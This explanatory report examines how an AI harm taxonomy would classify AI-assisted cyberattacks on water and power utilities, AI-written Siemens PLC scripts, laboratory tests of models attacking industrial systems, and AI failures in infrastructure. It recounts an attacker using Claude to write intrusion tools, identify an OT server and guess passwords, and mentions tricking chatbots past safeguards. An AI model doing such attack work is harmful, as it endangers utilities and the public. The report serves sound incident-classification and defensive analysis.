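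The EU column is hypothetical because the Lancaster and Amazon events happened outside the EU and before 2 August 2026, when the duty to report serious incidents was originally due to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the start date for a given system depends on the amended timetable. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems must send their reports to market surveillance authorities and not to the public. Even a serious incident at a European power company might therefore never reach the AIID.

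California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, is no more likely to cover these cases. Gomez and colleagues cite its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to computer failures at financial firms and uses several lower, measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption. A 13-hour outage would not meet the 24-hour threshold, but it could still qualify if it affected enough clients.

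## How does the taxonomy handle AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI that runs infrastructure?

An AI-assisted cyberattack on a water utility can count as AI harm under CSET's rules, and so can a mistake by AI that runs the utility's pumps. The attacks of 2026 are hard to classify because the evidence is limited. Investigators say that hackers used AI against industrial equipment in two cases, but they report no damage to the equipment. Other hackers did disrupt water and power that summer, but AI's part in those attacks is unknown.

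### Six ways in which AI causes harm

Hoffmann sorts AI harms into six "mechanisms" by how they come about. The first three in the table are intentional and the others are not. The examples are invented.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example at a water company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds an AI system to do harm | Criminals train a model to sabotage pumps |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer meant for other purposes | A hacker uses a chatbot to write tools for breaking into the company |
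| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what an AI system does | A hacker feeds false readings to the software that forecasts demand |
| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output | The software forecasts too little demand on a hot evening |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system don't correct it | An engineer approves an obviously wrong pump schedule |
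| Integration harm | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used | Leak detectors send out repair crews so often that they reach major bursts late |

For infrastructure, the main concerns are people using AI to attack a utility, hackers attacking AI that a utility relies on, and AI going wrong without any attacker. A cyberattack on controllers that follow fixed rules counts as AI harm only if the attackers used AI.

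Outsiders often can't tell which model an attacker used. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design. The distinction matters for deciding who should prevent the harm, but an annotator can assign a harm level without knowing which it was.

### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data, including civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, according to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Dragos joined the investigation after another firm, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material.

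The attacker used two commercial AI systems. OpenAI's GPT models mainly processed the collected data, while Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote the tools, refining them as it went. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes such as pumping. Claude identified the server as a valuable target, although the attacker had apparently not set out to find industrial equipment. It then researched the server and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the control system.

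CSET hasn't coded this case, but its rules suggest separate answers for the office network and the control system. The utility presumably paid to repair its office systems, which would be a financial loss and therefore a harm event. If the attacker stole customer records, an annotator might also record a violation of rights.

The attempt on the control system looks like a harm issue rather than a near miss, because a password that keeps an intruder out is an ordinary safeguard. Logging in would not by itself have harmed the water supply, and the attacker may only have wanted data.

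No infrastructure damage or loss of service was reported, but an annotator answering the infrastructure questions could reasonably list water as an affected sector because the intruder was inside a water utility's network.

### Would it have happened without the AI?

CSET's direct-link rule requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. An AI-assisted attack on a utility meets this requirement if the actual attacker would not have caused the harm without AI, even if a skilled hacker could have.

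The evidence linking Claude to the targeting of the control system is fairly strong. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial equipment, and Claude pointed out the server's importance. Without Claude, the attacker might have copied the office files and left. Claude's link to the office intrusion is less certain. Claude did much of the technical work, but it used publicly known techniques, and a determined attacker might have done the same thing more slowly.

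The rule is hard to apply when AI saves an attacker time. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. If the attacker would otherwise have done the same damage three weeks later, it isn't clear that the harm "would not have occurred" without AI. Such an attack would easily qualify under the database's looser "may" wording.

Read strictly, the rule also makes whether an attack counts as an AI harm depend on the attacker's skill. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure, including its controllers. Such a group might have written a damaging script by hand, while a novice could not. If both ran the same AI-written script and did identical damage, the rule could count only the novice's attack as an AI harm.

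A better reading would be based on what caused the attack as it actually happened. If AI wrote the script that did the damage, the link is direct. Hoffmann seems to take this approach, listing criminals' use of ChatGPT to create malware as an example of misuse without discussing whether they could have written it themselves.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The clearest official statement about AI-assisted attacks on American industrial equipment is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August 2026.

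The agencies warned that hackers were looking for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and targeting them with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change data on a controller. The agencies think the hackers are probably studying their targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The agencies do not identify the hackers or report any actual disruption.

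This would probably be another harm issue. The system that wrote the scripts is AI, although the controllers aren't. But the AI Incident Database might not accept the case, because the agencies describe a continuing campaign rather than a specific event.

The sector field could be misleading here. The agencies list six sectors as the most targeted: critical manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. If an annotator treated "targeted" as "affected", this one warning would add a case to each of the six sectors, even though no one had reported a stopped machine. Under the first edition's "caused harm" wording, the warning would not add a case to any sector.

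### The attacks on water and power in July 2026

Hackers did cause disruption that summer. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that a cyberattack in late July targeted the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The number of affected states later reached at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran.

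Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some took systems offline and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) also noted some flooding and loss of pressure. In late August, Sabin described the disruption as limited and the boil-water notices as precautionary.

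Also in July, suspected Iranian hackers forced a British power plant offline for four days. The government called the plant a "small-scale energy generator", and the shutdown did not noticeably affect the country's power supply, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026).

The connection between these attacks and AI is indirect. The AI-generated scripts target a type of device that, according to Sabin, played a key role in the attacks on American water systems, but that doesn't establish that the water hackers used the scripts. The method behind the British attack isn't public. A specialist at the security firm Nozomi Networks expressed "medium confidence" to Sabin that the same group carried out the American and British attacks, but the federal agencies haven't said who is behind the scripts.

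| Case | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Reported effect on infrastructure | Likely harm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey control system | Strong, from the attacker's own files | None, because the login attempts failed | Harm issue |
| Siemens controllers | A statement by five US agencies | None | Harm issue |
| US water systems | Indirect, through the type of device | Low pressure, some flooding, boil-water notices | Unclear |
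| British power plant | Unknown | Four days offline | Unclear |

Apart from the question about AI, the last two cases are easy to code. Both involved infrastructure damage, since a power plant that can't run has "diminished capability". The affected sectors were water and energy, and households that had to boil their tap water lost some access to a service. If investigators later showed that AI-written scripts did the damage, both cases could become harm events. Until then, the database's editors might well leave them out.

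Investigators learned about AI's role in the Monterrey attack because they recovered the attacker's files, which they usually won't be able to do. They can't always tell from a script whether a person or a model wrote it, so a database of AI incidents will probably miss some attacks in which AI mattered.

### What models can do in a laboratory

In October 2026, two security companies published tests of AI's ability to attack industrial systems. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), the first company, Frenos, gave ten models information about a potential target and asked each to plan the steps towards a particular objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

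Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts. The others varied widely:

| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the 36.2 percent score may be as worrying as the 90 percent score. The differences between models are hard to explain because Frenos didn't name any of them. Some of the weaker frontier models might have scored lower because they refused to help, but that is a guess. The researchers used a fairly simple setup, and one of them thought better supporting software could have raised the scores.

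Nobody carried out these plans. A plan that is correct on paper can still fail because a device has an unexpected setting or an operator notices something odd. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to collect.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory and had hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network they could work in and gave them no technical documents. According to Pogorelec, the models achieved all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Under the test's rules, the models had to wait for human approval before any physical action.

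This is stronger evidence than a written plan. It shows that each of the eight objectives was possible, but not how often a model would achieve it. The models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, so a better-protected plant could be harder to attack. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Real staff might have acted on those warnings if 16 minutes was long enough.

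The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a similar test. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on a simulated corporate network and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use, its performance rose by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money might therefore get further with the same model.

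CSET would classify these tests as harm issues at most, because the laboratory owners agreed to the attacks and nobody lost water or power.

### Does AI give attackers anything new?

Dragos believes that AI speeds up known methods and makes industrial systems easier for intruders in an office network to find, but that current models add no new industrial capability. It had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

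That assessment dates from May 2026. The federal warning about Siemens controllers and the October tests came later and are mostly consistent with it. The hackers targeting Siemens controllers exploit known weaknesses, and Booz Allen's models used moves a skilled engineer could have made. By 1 December, CISA had published a guide to defending against AI tools that rapidly find flaws and break into networks. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) notes that incidents had reached critical infrastructure organisations, but places the threat mainly in office networks and the buffer zone next to industrial networks, not at the controllers.

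Until recently, few hackers had the specialised knowledge needed to attack a controller. The federal agencies believe that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. If a lack of expertise held many attackers back, the number of attacks could rise a lot and do more harm, even with familiar methods.

All three companies sell security services, so they benefit when utilities worry. Frenos tests industrial systems for weaknesses (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments, and Dragos sells monitoring software. Dragos's view that AI adds no new industrial capability is somewhat more credible because alarm would probably be better for business. Its advice that utilities should buy more than preventive defences deserves more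 caution because Dragos sells detection.

### Attacks on a utility's own AI

If a water company lets AI schedule its pumps, hackers can attack the AI. Security specialists distinguish between attacks that extract confidential information, attacks that make a system perform badly, and attacks that stop it from working. Either of the last two could interrupt the water supply.

Hoffmann found that most attacks on AI systems in the AIID took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. An annotator would probably code a similar experiment on pump software as a harm issue, since a real attacker could plausibly exploit the same flaw.

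Outside the laboratory, people mostly attack AI systems to get around their safeguards. A hacker might trick a chatbot into writing malicious code and then use it against a power company that has no AI. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms in one incident, so this could count as both an attack on an AI system and misuse. Anyone counting attacks on infrastructure AI would have to check whose AI the hacker attacked.

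### When AI fails without an attacker

AI failures are the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. Hoffmann discusses no examples of AI running a power, water or gas network. This is only weak evidence that such AI is safe, because the AIID relies on news reports.

One of the examples concerns a critical sector, emergency services. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, an AI system that listens for gunfire. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers became slower to respond to 911 calls and less likely to arrest the perpetrator.

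Hoffmann classes this as integration harm because the harm came from the extra work, not from a malfunction. Under CSET's second edition, an annotator could list emergency services as an affected sector and record reduced access to a public service. Whether this counts as infrastructure damage is arguable, because the police response became less effective but no equipment broke.

CISA and partner agencies published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology in December 2025. According to GovWin's summary, *CISA’s Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT*, government contractors should keep people involved in decisions and keep checking the model after installation. They should also plan for AI-related emergencies, provide a quick way to bypass the AI or return to an earlier version, and support forensic analysis.

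The bypass is probably the most dependable of these measures. The water utilities that switched to manual operation in July could keep working without their usual controls. A utility could do the same when its AI malfunctions, as long as its staff still know how to run the pumps by hand.

Human supervision does not reliably prevent harm from AI. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that flagged 97 percent of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Two reviewers had to agree to invalidate a result, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. In many crashes involving driver-assistance systems, the system returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A control-room engineer could similarly trust a bad pump schedule or have no time to correct it.

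Under CSET's rules, the case would still count as an AI harm despite the engineer's mistake. The AI produced the bad schedule, so it is directly linked to the harm even if a person should have caught the error. The Delhi metro crash was different because the AI contributed nothing to the staff's mistake. Forensic records could help an annotator tell such cases apart, but only if the utility published them.
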